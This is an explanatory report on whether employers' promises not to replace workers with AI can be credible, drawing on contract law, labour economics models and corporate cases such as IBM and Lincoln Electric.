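# Can organisations credibly commit to not replacing workers with AI?

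## What exactly is promised when an employer says AI will not replace workers?

Many employers have told their workers that artificial intelligence will help them do their jobs, not take those jobs away. Unions have asked for the same assurance in their contracts, and some governments have offered it to public employees. Suppose an insurance company's chief executive tells a staff meeting, "AI will support our staff, not replace them." It is hard to say what the company would have to do to break this promise, and nobody can judge whether to believe it without knowing that.

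The question is pressing in late 2026 because employers outside the technology industry now name AI when they announce job cuts. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026), the monthly count by the American outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, put announced US cuts in November at 75,321, up 71% from October. Employers attributed 28% of them to AI, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), and the firm's Andy Challenger said consumer-goods makers and insurers were now among those citing it. From January to November, the firm counted 142,393 cuts attributed to AI, 21% of all those announced, according to the Chinese financial site 中财网 in *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). These figures need some care because total announced cuts were 41% lower than in the same months of 2025, and the attributions rely on the reasons employers choose to give.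 Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) compared those reasons with labor data, which did not support them.

### What the sentence leaves open

The plainest way to replace people is a layoff, in which the employer ends a person's job for business reasons rather than conduct. (In Britain the term is compulsory redundancy, in Germany operational dismissal.) If the insurer dismisses forty claims clerks because a program now reads the claim forms, most of those at the meeting would call the promise broken. But the insurer can get to the same number of clerks by attrition, which means not replacing people who leave or retire. If forty clerks go over three years and the insurer hires no one in their place, the chief executive can truthfully say that the company dismissed no one. Long timetables make this easier. Blumenfeld notes that Procter & Gamble said in November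 it plans to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, and a company with four years to do it could make much of that reduction without layoffs.

The phrase "our staff" is no clearer. It presumably means the people now on the payroll. It may or may not include people the company would otherwise have hired in 2028, who will probably never know that they missed out on a job. It is also unclear whether the promise covers agency temps or outside contractors, such as a firm that answers the phones at weekends. An employer that wants to keep its word to its own employees may well cut these workers first.

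In this report, displacement means the loss of a job, hours, grade or pay because a machine or program now does the work. A proofreader who drops from five days a week to three because software does the first pass has been displaced, though she still has a job. Redeployment means moving a worker whose tasks have gone to another job with the same employer, and it can be a promotion or an unacknowledged demotion. *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* (Stan, 2026) reports a forecast by the research firm Forrester that employers will reverse half of their AI layoffs, but by hiring offshore or at lower wages. An employer that did this could claim that people still do the work, but the workers it laid off might still consider themselves replaced.

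"Support" suggests augmentation, in which AI helps people do their work and they keep their jobs. For example, a program drafts a letter, and a clerk checks it and deals with the angry customer. The word fits less well once the company buys an AI agent, a system that carries out a multi-step task with little human direction. An agent might read a claim, check the policy, approve the payment and write to the customer, leaving the clerk little to do.

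Finally, the chief executive gave no date. A job guarantee, by contrast, is a binding promise of continued employment or pay to named or described workers for a stated time, such as to all claims clerks until the end of 2030. Many job guarantees cover only people employed on a set date. These closed-group guarantees protect fewer people as members leave. If one covers the 1,000 people on the payroll on 1 January 2027, and 300 of them have left by 2032, it protects the remaining 700 but no one hired after 1 January 2027.

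### Promising a cause or promising a result

Most of these gaps result from the choice between a causal clause and an outcome clause. A causal clause applies only if AI or new technology caused the job loss. An outcome clause requires a countable result, such as no layoffs or a minimum headcount, whatever the cause.

A call centre with 400 agents might install a chatbot in the spring, lose a large client in the autumn and lay off 100 agents in the winter. If its contract says "no agent will lose their job because of AI", the manager could plausibly blame the lost client and the agents could plausibly blame the chatbot. Settling the dispute would mean estimating how many agents the centre would have needed without the chatbot, and the company holds the call logs and budgets required for that estimate. The agents could check a clause that says "no layoffs before 2030" without those records,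 because any layoff before then would break it.

An outcome clause is riskier for the employer because it covers jobs lost to recessions and departing clients as well as those lost to the company's own chatbot. Employers therefore have reason to resist such clauses or to want something in return. Outcome clauses can also leave gaps. If 15% of the agents leave each year and the company hires nobody, 400 agents become 246 after three years, and the company has still kept its no-layoff clause. A minimum headcount would prevent that, but it would let the company replace experienced agents with cheaper ones.

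| What the call centre does | "No job loss because of AI" | "No layoffs before 2030" | "At least 400 agents until 2030" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lays off 100 agents after the chatbot takes their calls | Breach, if the agents can prove the cause | Breach | Breach |
| Lays off 100 agents after losing a client | No breach | Breach | Breach |
| Lets 100 agents leave and hires nobody | Arguable | No breach | Breach |
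| Lays off 100 agents and hires 100 cheaper ones | No breach, unless AI was the cause | Breach | No breach |
| Keeps all 400 agents on three days a week | Probably no breach | No breach | No breach |

Executives already discuss job cuts in terms of whether AI caused them. In August 2026, Axios' *CEOs shift messaging around AI and layoffs* collected several examples. Etsy's chief executive said that 220 job cuts "weren't driven by AI", though AI was changing the skills the company needs. Microsoft's chief people officer said much the same about 4,800 roles the company had eliminated the month before. These statements may well be accurate, but if either company had signed a clause ruling out only job cuts caused by AI, the statement would have been its defence, and employees would have had to disprove it.

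### Sincere, enforceable, credible

People who ask whether an employer "really means it" are asking about sincerity, which is what the employer intends when making the promise. Enforceability is a separate matter, and depends on whether somebody else can obtain a remedy from a court, an arbitrator or a regulator if the employer breaks the promise. A promise is credible if the employer will still find it best to keep it, or be compelled to, once keeping it has become expensive. The economic historian Douglass North, in *Institutions and Credible Commitment*, takes from the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle two ways in which a commitment can be credible. In the motivational sense, the parties still want to honour it when the time comes. In the imperative sense, they cannot do otherwise, because somebody compels them or because they have given up the power to choose.

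A promise can have one of these properties and lack the others. In 1977 rumours spread that United States Steel would close two old mills in Youngstown, Ohio, where 3,500 people worked. *Local 1330, United Steel Workers of America v. United States Steel Corporation* (1980), a ruling by the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit, quotes what the steelworkers said managers had told them over a telephone hotline for employees. The local superintendent said that there were no immediate plans to close the mills and that their future depended on their becoming profitable. In January 1978 a reporter asked the company's chairman whether the mills would have to close at some point, and he answered "Yup." The next day a new superintendent used the hotline to counter this, promising his own best effort. He may well have been sincere, but the decision was the corporation's, and its chairman already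 expected to close the mills. The company did decide to close them, and the trial judge found that it had made no enforceable promise.

The case of P&O Ferries, a British ferry operator, shows that enforceable duties can also fail when an employer is willing to pay the cost of breaching them. In March 2022 it dismissed 786 workers without consulting their unions, in breach of both the law and its labour contracts, The Independent reported. It replaced them with cheaper agency crew, not AI. The chief executive, Peter Hebblethwaite, told members of parliament that the company had certainly been obliged to consult, but "we chose not to do so", according to Transport Network's *P&O's boss admits it chose to break law*. He said this was because the unions would never have agreed, Euronews (2022) reported. He also told the committee that the company would compensate everybody in full, according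 to another report by The Independent. Lloyd's List's *Law-breaking P&O Ferries set to escape penalties over seafarer sackings* explained that a gap in the law was likely to spare the company unlimited fines, and that its parent company was covering the bill.

IKEA comes close to the reverse case, in which an employer keeps people on although nobody could force it to. In 2021 the furniture company launched a customer-service chatbot called Billie, and over the next two years it trained 8,500 call-centre workers as interior design advisers. It had a commercial reason to keep them, since remote sales and advice brought in 1.3 billion euros in the 2022 financial year, 3.3% of sales at Ingka, the group that runs most IKEA stores, according to PYMNTS's *IKEA Turned 8,500 Call Agents Into Design Consultants*. Billie now assists 74% of the customers who use it, up from 47% in its first two years,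 CX Today reports. In July 2026, *Inside Ikea's big bet on humans in the age of AI* (Zillman, 2026) still described a company "remaking—not replacing" its workforce. But IKEA seems to have been careful not to promise anything. Asked whether AI would reduce headcount, a manager said "That's not what we're seeing right now," RTÉ reported in 2023. A commercial reason to keep workers also lasts only while business is good. At the end of 2026, naTemat's *IKEA zarabia mniej i tnie etaty* (2026) reported lower sales, closed stores and 850 lost jobs. A promise limited to cuts caused by AI would not have covered jobs lost to weak sales.

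### Who can enforce the promise, and who can withdraw it

Promises about AI and jobs come in four forms. The weakest is the public statement, such as a speech, an interview or a message to all employees. The employer can withdraw it at any time with another statement, and usually nobody can enforce it, although customers, recruits and newspapers may punish the employer for breaking it. Under the American doctrine of promissory estoppel, a court may enforce an informal promise if the speaker should have expected people to act on it, they did act on it, and only enforcement can avoid injustice. The Youngstown steelworkers relied on this doctrine, arguing that they had raised productivity because managers told them it would save the mills. But they had little evidence, and the Sixth Circuit noted that there was no written document, no board authorisation and no stated period.

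A company policy is at least in writing, and in some places employees can sue to enforce it. In 1986 the telephone company Pacific Bell adopted a policy of offering managers retraining and reassignment if their jobs disappeared, for as long as no change materially affected its business plan. It told them that this condition was "not intended to be an 'easy out'". Pacific Bell dropped the policy in 1992 to gain flexibility. In the lawsuit that followed, it chose not to argue that the condition had been met, but it still won. The California Supreme Court ruled 4–3 in *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000) that an employer may end a policy of indefinite duration after a reasonable time and with reasonable notice, as long as it doesn't affect vested benefits such as pensions. The majority said the promise was "fully enforceable" until then. The dissenters replied that such a promise was only as good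 as the employer's desire to keep it. Courts in a minority of states, including Arizona, agree with the dissenters and require employees' consent to end such a policy, so how much a written policy protects employees depends partly on where they work.

The third form is the collective agreement, a contract that a union negotiates with an employer for a whole group of workers. The union enforces it, usually through arbitration, in which an outsider whom both sides accept makes a binding decision. Neither side can withdraw alone before the contract expires, unless it contains a reopener, a clause that lets either side renegotiate a term early. A three-year contract might reopen its AI article after eighteen months. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, a November 2026 brief that calls for stronger bargaining law, reports that unions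 have already won protections against displacement in this way. Not every union has the same stake, however. Hsu and Martin (2026), in *Labor unions nationwide are navigating the explosive growth of AI*, found that the building trades were already profiting from the construction of data centres.

An arbitrator can enforce only what the parties wrote down. The Youngstown workers' collective agreement, in force until at least August 1980, barred the arbitration board from adding to its terms. It left plant closings to the company's "sole judgment" and gave workers with three or more years of service between four and eight weeks of severance pay. In Germany and several other European countries, workers also have works councils, which all employees of a workplace elect, whether or not they belong to a union. The law gives these councils rights to information and consultation, and on some matters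 the employer needs their agreement.

The last form is a statute, which an employer cannot withdraw because only the legislature can repeal or amend it. Its text determines what the employer must do and whether a regulator, a union or the individual worker can enforce it. Section 188 of a British act of 1992, which P&O ignored, requires employers to consult unions in good time about redundancies. P&O could have obeyed it and still dismissed the crews once the consultation was over.

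## Why would an employer make such a promise, and when would it pay to break it?

An employer that promises not to replace its staff gives up a way to cut costs, and it usually wants something in return, often their help. For example, an insurer that buys a program to process claims needs its clerks to correct the program's mistakes, explain why they approved unusual claims in the past, and follow the new procedure rather than quietly work around it. Clerks who expect to lose their jobs to the program have little reason to do any of this.

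### What the employer gains from workers who feel safe

The clerks' knowledge can be worth a lot. Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Expertise capture in workplace AI*, describe a rollout in which more than 5,000 customer-support workers received an assistant trained on the conversations of successful colleagues. The assistant spread the best agents' habits to other workers. Productivity rose by 15% on average, and novices and lower-skilled workers gained most.

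Workers who understand that AI can learn from recordings of their work become less willing to share what they know. Cullen, Li and Li (2025) surveyed 1,039 American workers in early 2025 for *Labor as Capital*. In areas such as client interaction and project management, over 80% said they had know-how that their employer had never written down. The researchers then showed each worker one of two short videos, chosen at random. Both showed AI doing office tasks, but only one explained that such systems can learn from recordings of employees at work. Workers who saw the explanation scored 35% higher on an index of unwillingness to share their knowledge, for example by documenting their work or giving a recorded demonstration. More of them said they would slow down or avoid monitored systems, though that difference was not statistically significant.

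Those answers had no financial consequences for the workers, so a later version of the experiment put money at stake. Its 971 participants earned income by answering online surveys, and the researchers offered them a $10 bonus for permission to use their past answers. *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports that 41% of those who had seen the explanation refused, compared with 25% of the others. The bonus was small, survey-taking is not most people's main job, and neither version of the experiment offered a job guarantee. The experiments therefore suggest that fear of replacement leads workers to withhold knowledge, but they don't show how much more workers would share if employers promised not to replace them.

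Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, asked 61 professionals to do a simulated task from their own occupation, such as handling a private complaint about a manager. Software extracted reusable advice from what they wrote, and the researchers asked the participants whether their organisation could share it. One of the 31 people asked about sharing it with human professionals refused, compared with seven of the 30 asked about sharing it with AI systems. Comments in the AI group turned to replacement and loss of control. The sample is small, and more than three-quarters of the AI group still agreed to share.

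Employers also need people to use the new tools. In a December 2025 survey of nearly 2,000 Americans, workers' use of AI depended on whether they thought it would make them more productive now and, more strongly, on whether they thought it was worth learning for their careers, according to WashU's *Research highlights who wins, loses in AI-influenced job market*. A clerk who expects to be out of work next year may still want to learn a general-purpose chatbot, but she has less reason to master her employer's own claims program.

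Layoffs can also affect the output of workers who keep their jobs. For *Measuring Indirect Effects of Unfair Employer Behavior on Worker Productivity* (2017), later accepted by the Economic Journal, Heinz, Jeworrek and colleagues rented a German call centre and hired 195 people to work two shifts each, a week apart, on a telephone survey. In two of the three groups, the researchers dismissed about a fifth of the workers after the first shift. They told the remaining workers in one of these groups that colleagues had been laid off at random to reduce costs, and those in the other only that there would be fewer staff. Nobody in the third group was dismissed.

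The workers who learned about the layoffs made about 12% fewer calls than the other two groups. They started about eight minutes later and stopped about twelve minutes earlier. They also completed interviews in 15.3% of possible cases, against 20.4% in the group that had shrunk without explanation. Fear for their own jobs can hardly explain the drop, because everyone was paid on arrival and knew there would be no third shift. The researchers attribute it to a feeling that the employer had treated colleagues unfairly. When they described the experiment to 43 German human-resources managers, the managers' average prediction of the drop was very accurate, so employers probably know about this effect.

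The experiment covered a single shift of three and a half hours. Choosing people at random is also an unusually provocative way to cut staff, so an employer with a better explanation might see a smaller drop in effort. The group that had shrunk without explanation worked as hard as the group that had not shrunk, which suggests that an employer can avoid much of the drop by cutting quietly, for instance through attrition.

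The threat of replacement can also make the remaining workers more expensive. *Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics* (Cheng, Dogan and Yildirim, 2025) shows this with a theoretical model in which workers act one after another, and each can see whether the person before him made an effort. If one worker slacks, those after him do too, and fear of setting this off keeps everyone working. An AI agent always does its task, so slacking doesn't spread past it, and a worker who suspects that AI will follow him can slack with less risk to the project. The manager must then pay him more to keep him working. In some cases the manager does best to leave available AI unused. The model assumes that AI's effort costs the employer as much as a worker's effort costs the worker, so it may understate the temptation to replace workers when AI is much cheaper.

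### Why the reason to keep the promise fades

Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it is the best one when announced but no longer the best when the time comes to carry it out, even though nothing unexpected has happened. A no-replacement promise can easily have this problem. In the spring, the insurer needs its clerks to teach the program, so it benefits from promising them their jobs. By the following spring, they have taught it, and the insurer already has most of what it wanted from the promise. Keeping the promise now means paying people whose work the program can do.

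The insurer can keep the knowledge even if it breaks the promise. Ekelhart and colleagues trace what can happen to a single correction. A support worker rejects the assistant's reply to a customer and writes a better one that grants an exception for hardship. The system stores both replies, a quality team approves the worker's version as an example, and engineers use the pair to tune the assistant and later its successor. The company could find and delete the correction early on, but after the tuning it survives only as a change spread across the numbers that determine the model's output. Nobody can reliably remove one worker's share of that change, and the company keeps the benefit when the worker leaves.

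Cullen and colleagues model this problem in two periods. In the first, workers decide how much of their knowledge to reveal. In the second, the firm bargains with them over pay, and if it cannot agree with a worker, it can instead use an AI system trained on what the workers revealed. The first-period contract cannot fix second-period pay or employment. Workers who expect this hold knowledge back, which reduces output in the first period and makes the AI worse in the second. Under some conditions, the firm ends up worse off than if the AI did not exist. It could then gain by committing not to train AI on its workers' data, if they believed the commitment.

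In the model in *Incentivizing Knowledge Transfers* (2025), an expert trains a novice for a principal, such as the owner of the business, and neither side can commit to anything. The expert keeps teaching because the principal would incur a "catch-up cost" by defaulting. Without that cost, the expert would teach nothing until the last period. A higher cost speeds up the teaching and leaves the principal better off, even though the principal never incurs it. An employer in a similar position could benefit from making its promise expensive to break.

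Workers could also ask for money up front instead of relying on a promise. In the survey by Cullen and colleagues, 70% of the workers asked favoured a right to sell their own work data for AI development. But if ten clerks know much the same things, the insurer needs to buy from only a few of them, and each sale weakens the bargaining position of the rest. In the model, workers get none of the gains from AI if their knowledge is identical. They avoid undercutting one another by owning the data together and bargaining as a group.

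How quickly the employer's reason fades depends on the work. An insurer that changes its policies every few months will keep needing clerks who can tell the program what changed, but one that is running down a book of old policies whose terms never change may need to ask them only once.

### A rough condition for keeping the promise

A small calculation can put these pieces together. It is an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose that replacing one job saves the employer *s* dollars a year after it has paid for the AI. Breaking the promise also costs the employer *b* dollars a year in lost cooperation for each job replaced, and a one-off sum *P* in severance, damages, bad publicity and the like. If the yearly amounts go on indefinitely and the employer discounts the future at a rate *r*, a yearly dollar is worth 1/*r* dollars today. Breaking the promise is then worth

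(*s* − *b*)/*r* − *P*

per job. The employer keeps its word if this comes to zero or less, which means

*s* ≤ *b* + *rP*.

With *b* = $8,000, *P* = $60,000 and *r* = 10%, the limit is $8,000 + $6,000 = $14,000 a year. An employer that could save $12,000 a year by replacing a clerk would therefore keep her. If AI improves until replacing her saves $40,000 a year, lost cooperation still offsets only $8,000, so the one-off cost has to offset the other $32,000 a year. *P* would have to be $320,000 to do that.

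| Case | *b* | *P* | *r* | Largest yearly saving at which the employer keeps its word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $8,000 | $60,000 | 10% | $14,000 |
| After the clerks have taught the program | $2,000 | $60,000 | 10% | $8,000 |
| More patient employer | $8,000 | $60,000 | 5% | $11,000 |
| Much larger cost of breach | $8,000 | $320,000 | 10% | $40,000 |

The second row shows time inconsistency. The employer that could save $12,000 keeps its promise at the starting point, but does better by breaking it once the clerks have taught the program and *b* has dropped to $2,000, even though AI has become no cheaper. In practice, *s* is likely to rise at the same time, because AI costs have been falling.

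In the third row, an employer that cares more about the future has more reason to break the promise, because the cost *P* falls due at once while the savings arrive over many years. This may seem odd, since people usually expect patient employers to be more trustworthy.

The calculation assumes that the promise is permanent and that the employer always pays *P* for breaking it. A guarantee with an end date needs a smaller penalty because the employer gives up fewer years of savings. If the employer expects to escape the penalty half the time, *P* has to be twice as large to have the same effect. The calculation also leaves out uncertainty about how well the AI will work. An employer who is unsure may wait even when the condition favours breaking the promise, because dismissed staff are hard to get back.

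The value of *b* also depends on how many people the employer wants to replace. Suppose a company with 100 workers lays off 20, and the other 80 produce 12% less, as in the call-centre experiment. The company loses the output of another 9.6 workers, or nearly half a worker for each job cut. If it lays off 80 instead, the same 12% drop among the remaining 20 loses the output of only 2.4 workers, or 0.03 for each job cut. Heinz and colleagues measured the drop over a single shift, so it may not last. But whatever the right percentage is, the risk of losing the remaining workers' goodwill gives the employer a much stronger reason to avoid a small cut than a large one.

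### Informal promises and new owners

Workers, rather than a court, impose the cost *b* on the employer by withdrawing their effort or their knowledge. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2002), in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm*, call agreements of this sort relational contracts, meaning informal agreements sustained by the value of future relationships. These agreements have to be self-enforcing. As *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts* explains, each side acts in its own interest, and what it does now depends on how it expects the other to respond later.

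For example, a manager might promise a worker a $5,000 year-end bonus without putting it in writing. If the manager didn't pay, the worker would put in less effort, costing the company $1,000 a year from then on. At a discount rate of 10%, that loss is worth $10,000 today, so the manager pays the bonus. At 25%, it is worth only $4,000, so the manager keeps the money. A more patient employer is more trustworthy in this case because breaking the promise brings an immediate gain but a lasting loss.

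A promise not to replace workers with AI is harder to sustain through the threat that workers will stop cooperating if it is broken. Breaking it brings the employer a gain every year, and the threat is only as strong as the employer's future need for the workers. A call centre that expects to need its agents for another twenty years has a reason to treat them well. If its managers think an AI agent will take most of the calls in two years, they have far less to lose by breaking the promise.

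Baker and colleagues find that the choice of who owns what can also help sustain a promise, because the temptation to break an informal agreement depends on whether the two parties belong to one firm or trade as separate ones. Shleifer and Summers (1988), in *Breach of Trust in Hostile Takeovers*, argue that shareholders can make unwritten promises to employees believable by hiring trustworthy managers and making them hard to remove. In their account, a hostile takeover, in which a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes, lets shareholders remove those managers and break the promises. Shleifer and Summers thought that most of the rise in the companies' value in such a takeover probably came from losses to others, such as employees and subcontractors, rather than from better management.

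Later evidence did not support this as a general account of takeovers. In a 1990 study of union wages after American takeovers, the economist Joshua Rosett found that union members' losses could explain only a small part of shareholders' gains. His test covered written union contracts, though, while Shleifer and Summers were mainly concerned with unwritten promises.

Their mechanism can still matter in a particular company, even without a hostile bid. A chief executive who told staff in 2026 that AI would support them may have retired by 2029. The successor never made the promise, so breaking it does less damage to the successor's own reputation, which lowers *P* in the condition above. A collective agreement is less exposed to this because it binds the company and stays in force when its managers or shareholders change.

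### What happens when rivals automate too

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, argue that competition can push firms to automate more than is good even for their owners, because workers are also customers. A firm that replaces its workers keeps the whole saving, while most of the resulting loss in sales falls on its rivals.

In a simple example of the model, ten identical firms (*N* = 10) sell in the same market. A worker costs 100 a year (*w*) and an AI that does the same job costs 30 (*c*), so each replaced job saves 70 (*s*). Firms automate the easiest jobs first, so the cost of integrating AI rises with each job. With the difficulty parameter *k* set at 100, a firm that has automated half its jobs faces an integration cost of 50 for the next one.

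Laid-off workers recover 30% of their lost pay through new jobs or benefits (η = 0.3), and workers spend half their income on this market's products (λ = 0.5). Each replaced job therefore reduces the market's total sales by

λ(1 − η)*w* = 0.5 × 0.7 × 100 = 35.

The ten firms share this loss equally, so the firm that replaced the worker loses only 3.5 in sales. It keeps automating until the integration cost of the next job equals 70 − 3.5, by which point it has automated 66.5% of its jobs. If the ten firms decided together, they would count the whole loss of 35 and stop at 35%.

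Recognising the problem does not help any single firm. The table uses the model's profit formula to show the change in one firm's yearly profit per initial job, compared with a case where no firm automates.

| | The other nine automate 35% | The other nine automate 66.5% |
|---|---|---|
| This firm automates 35% | +6.1 | −3.8 |
| This firm automates 66.5% | +11.1 | +1.2 |

This firm earns about 5 more by automating 66.5%, whatever the other nine do, which makes that choice a dominant strategy. All ten firms therefore automate 66.5%, and each earns 1.2 when it could have earned 6.1. Far more workers are also out of a job.

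The firms could agree to limit automation, but each would gain by secretly automating more, and rivals cannot easily see how many jobs a firm has automated. An agreement among only some of them would partly solve the problem. If five of the ten firms joined and kept to it, those five would automate 52.5% of their jobs, and the rest would stay at 66.5%.

Giving workers a share of profits does little to reduce automation. Workers would spend some of the money in this market, so firms would bear slightly more of the damage they cause. But even if all ten firms gave their workers all their profits, automation would fall only from 66.5% to about 63.6%. No firm would share profits voluntarily, since each dollar it gave away would bring back about five cents in sales.

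Retraining narrows the gap between how much firms automate and how much would be best for them jointly, but it doesn't save the original jobs. If displaced workers recovered 60% of their pay instead of 30%, each replaced job would cost the market only 20 in sales. The jointly best level of automation would then rise from 35% to 50%, and the actual level would rise slightly to 68%. The gap would close only if displaced workers recovered all their lost pay. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also find that a universal basic income and a tax on profits would leave automation unchanged, because neither affects the gain from replacing one more worker.

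They conclude that a tax on automation would work. For each job a firm replaced, the government would charge it for the sales its rivals lose, here 35 − 3.5 = 31.5. The firm's gain from replacing a worker would fall from 66.5 to 35, and it would choose to stop at 35%. The government would need to know how much each firm had automated, but unlike a rival firm, it can demand payroll and purchasing records. A tax in one country might push automation abroad.

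The result depends on strong assumptions. The firms choose once and simultaneously, whereas real competitors watch one another for years and could punish a firm that broke an agreement. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas answer that automation is hard to observe and hard to reverse, so the punishment would come too late. They also treat all firms as identical, but a firm that sells mainly abroad or to wealthy customers would have less reason to join an agreement, because layoffs at home would hardly affect its sales.

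The assumption that workers spend half their income in one market matters even more. That may be reasonable for a whole economy, but few workers spend half their pay on insurance or software. If they spent 5%, the ten firms would automate about 69.7% of their jobs and the joint optimum would be 66.5%, so the trap would almost disappear. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that a model with several sectors would make the problem worse, because layoffs in one reduce spending in all the others. They may be right, but in that case the harm is spread over thousands of firms, and an agreement among competitors in one industry would do little to reduce it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also acknowledge that displacement is not yet large enough for the effect to show up in profits.

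The 35% rate maximises the owners' total profit. It is not a recommendation for workers, more than a third of whom would still be displaced. If the calculation gave workers' income a weight of one third and profits a weight of two thirds, the best rate in this example would be zero.

A firm's promise to its own staff differs from the restraint between rivals that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas model, because employees can count layoffs at their own workplace and a union can enforce a contract that no competitor could. Bargaining with staff also has a larger effect in their model than their main conclusion suggests. If workers at all ten firms won severance pay of 20 for each replaced job, automation would fall from 66.5% to 47.5%, and 19 more people in every hundred would keep their jobs. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas count bargaining as a failure because automation would still be higher than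 the firms would choose jointly.

The model is more useful for estimating how much keeping a promise might cost an employer. In the example, a firm that has promised its staff to stop at 35% loses 3.8 per job when its nine rivals go on to 66.5%, but it would have gained 1.2 by following them. Keeping the promise therefore leaves the firm worse off by 5 a year per job, and its managers will have a reason to look for a way out of it unless keeping workers' cooperation or avoiding the cost of a breach is worth at least that much.

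## Have employers' own no-layoff pledges survived cost pressure?

IBM, Southwest Airlines and Lincoln Electric, an Ohio maker of welding equipment, all followed no-layoff policies for decades. IBM abandoned its policy in 1993 and Southwest in 2025, but Lincoln was still keeping its guarantee in 2023, 65 years after making it official. Since 2023, employers have made similar statements about AI. Most of these are too recent or too loosely worded for anyone to say yet whether they will hold.

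### How IBM's policy gave way

IBM called its no-layoff policy "full employment". In September 1983 its chief executive, John Opel, explained the policy in a letter to all managers, which appears in IBM's *Thirty Years of Management Briefings* (1988). He wrote that it grew out of IBM's respect for the individual, and he made every manager responsible for hiring the right number of people, working out which skills the company would need and retraining employees in time. His request was to "do our very best to preserve it", which is less than a guarantee. Dick Hallock, IBM's director of employee relations in the early 1990s, was franker, calling full employment "a function of our prosperity".

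In ordinary times, IBM's no-layoff policy protected people from automation. In Galagan's *IBM Gets Its Arms Around Education*, an IBM executive says of employees whose work had disappeared because of technology or a reorganisation, "we train them for other jobs instead of laying them off." IBM could do this while it was growing because it usually had new jobs for the people it retrained.

Avoiding layoffs became harder for IBM after 1985, when its headcount peaked at 405,000. Most analysts thought the company had hired and built for sales that never came, according to the Los Angeles Times' *IBM Hopes Incentives Will Help Trim U.S. Work Force*. In 1986 IBM offered employees money to retire early, and said this would "help preserve IBM's full-employment tradition".

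By 1991 the offers had become harder to refuse. Carroll (1991), in *IBM Wants Its Managers to Encourage Certain Workers to Leave the Company*, described a programme in which managers picked the people they wanted to go. Those who accepted received two weeks' pay for each year of service, while those who left later would get only one, so an employee with 20 years at IBM stood to lose 20 weeks' pay by waiting. IBM also told managers to warn marginal employees who wanted to stay that they might face pay cuts or eventual dismissal. A spokesman said that IBM would force nobody to leave under the programme, so by its own definition the company still had no layoffs.

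Before IBM abandoned its no-layoff policy, it warned shareholders in an annual report that if it needed further large reductions, "we will reassess full employment and do what is best for IBM", Tech Monitor reported. It then lost $4.97 billion in 1992. On 24 February 1993, IBM (1993) announced that it would eliminate more than 500 positions at its headquarters and that "layoffs will be required". The Los Angeles Times' *IBM to Begin Forced Layoffs* noted that the company had already eliminated more than 100,000 jobs in six years by persuading people to quit. The no-layoff policy did not save those jobs, but it meant that the people who left were paid to go.

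The cuts soon grew. Miller (1993), in *IBM Is Planning $2 Billion Charge To Slash Jobs*, reported in July that about 50,000 people would leave that year, reducing the headcount to about 250,000. He called the layoffs among them IBM's first in half a century, while Marketplace's *IBM* (2016) puts the period without layoffs at seven decades. Each departure cost IBM an average of roughly $100,000. Under the condition for keeping a promise set out earlier, this was a weak deterrent, because at a 10% discount rate a one-off cost of $100,000 offsets a saving of only $10,000 a year, far less than an IBM salary.

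Shleifer and Summers' theory that new managers break old promises doesn't fit this case well. John Akers, chief executive since the mid-1980s, was still in the job when IBM announced the layoffs. In 1988 he had written in the foreword to the management briefings that "we have nurtured our heritage". His successor, Louis Gerstner, arrived in April 1993, when the cuts were already under way. IBM dropped the policy without a change of management, once its main business, mainframe computers, was in decline.

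*The Decline and Rise of IBM* argues that IBM's difficulties came partly from breaking its promise of job security and neglecting its commitments to customers. IBM made a huge loss in 1992, before the formal layoffs, so the layoffs can't have started those difficulties. The argument is more plausible if the breach began with the pressure on employees in 1991, when some were already complaining about morale. IBM executives said at the time that internal surveys showed morale was high.

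IBM now talks about employment differently. In November 2025, during another round of job cuts, a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company routinely reviews its workforce and will "at times rebalance accordingly".

### Why Lincoln Electric's guarantee has lasted

Lincoln's managers considered automation when they designed their policy. James Lincoln, who ran the company for decades, reasoned that factory workers hold back if they think higher productivity will lead to layoffs, and that secure workers would accept new methods and machines. *A $12 billion manufacturing powerhouse has avoided layoffs for 70 years* (Colvin, 2023) reports that Lincoln began its Guaranteed Continuous Employment Plan as a trial in 1951 and made it official in 1958. Nobody at the company is sure when its last layoff was, but documents suggest it was no later than 1951.

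Under its plan, Lincoln Electric promises not to lay off production workers in its northeast Ohio factories for lack of business once they have completed three years of service. It guarantees them at least 30 hours of work a week for 49 weeks a year, according to Sharplin, Schuler and Werner (2018), in *The Lincoln Electric Company*. In return, workers must do overtime when the company schedules it and move to another job when asked, according to the University of Alberta's *Lincoln Electric*, teaching notes based partly on a book by Frank Koller. They have no guaranteed rate of pay, and the plan stops protecting them if they fall below the company's performance standards. Koller told Marketplace (2010) that the plan was "definitely not a job for life" but a bargain between the company and its workers.

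The written terms of Lincoln's plan aren't much stronger than those of the Pacific Bell policy, which a court allowed Pacific Bell to end with reasonable notice. Lincoln tells investors that the plan doesn't guarantee employment if events beyond its control seriously restrict normal operations. It can also end the plan at the close of any year, without giving a reason, on six months' notice. Yet Lincoln has kept the promise through several severe downturns.

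Lincoln's sales fell by 32% in 1982. Sharplin and colleagues report that the company put most of its non-salaried workers on 30-hour weeks for varying periods, reassigned many of them and let the workforce shrink slightly through attrition. It laid nobody off, made a profit and paid the usual year-end bonuses. Many employees grumbled about the short weeks. Lincoln also raised the qualifying period for its no-layoff pledge from two years to three during that recession, so recent recruits had to wait longer for protection when they were most likely to need it.

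Lincoln responded similarly to the financial crisis. In February 2009, it said it would keep hours reduced, reassign employees, cancel merit raises and suspend its contributions to retirement savings, according to The Fabricator's *Lincoln Electric announces cost-saving measures* (2009). Executives would lose up to 45% of their total pay. The company offered about 2,900 Cleveland employees money to leave, and about 300 took voluntary retirement, according to PBS's *Lincoln Electric*. The working week fell from about 50 hours to 32.

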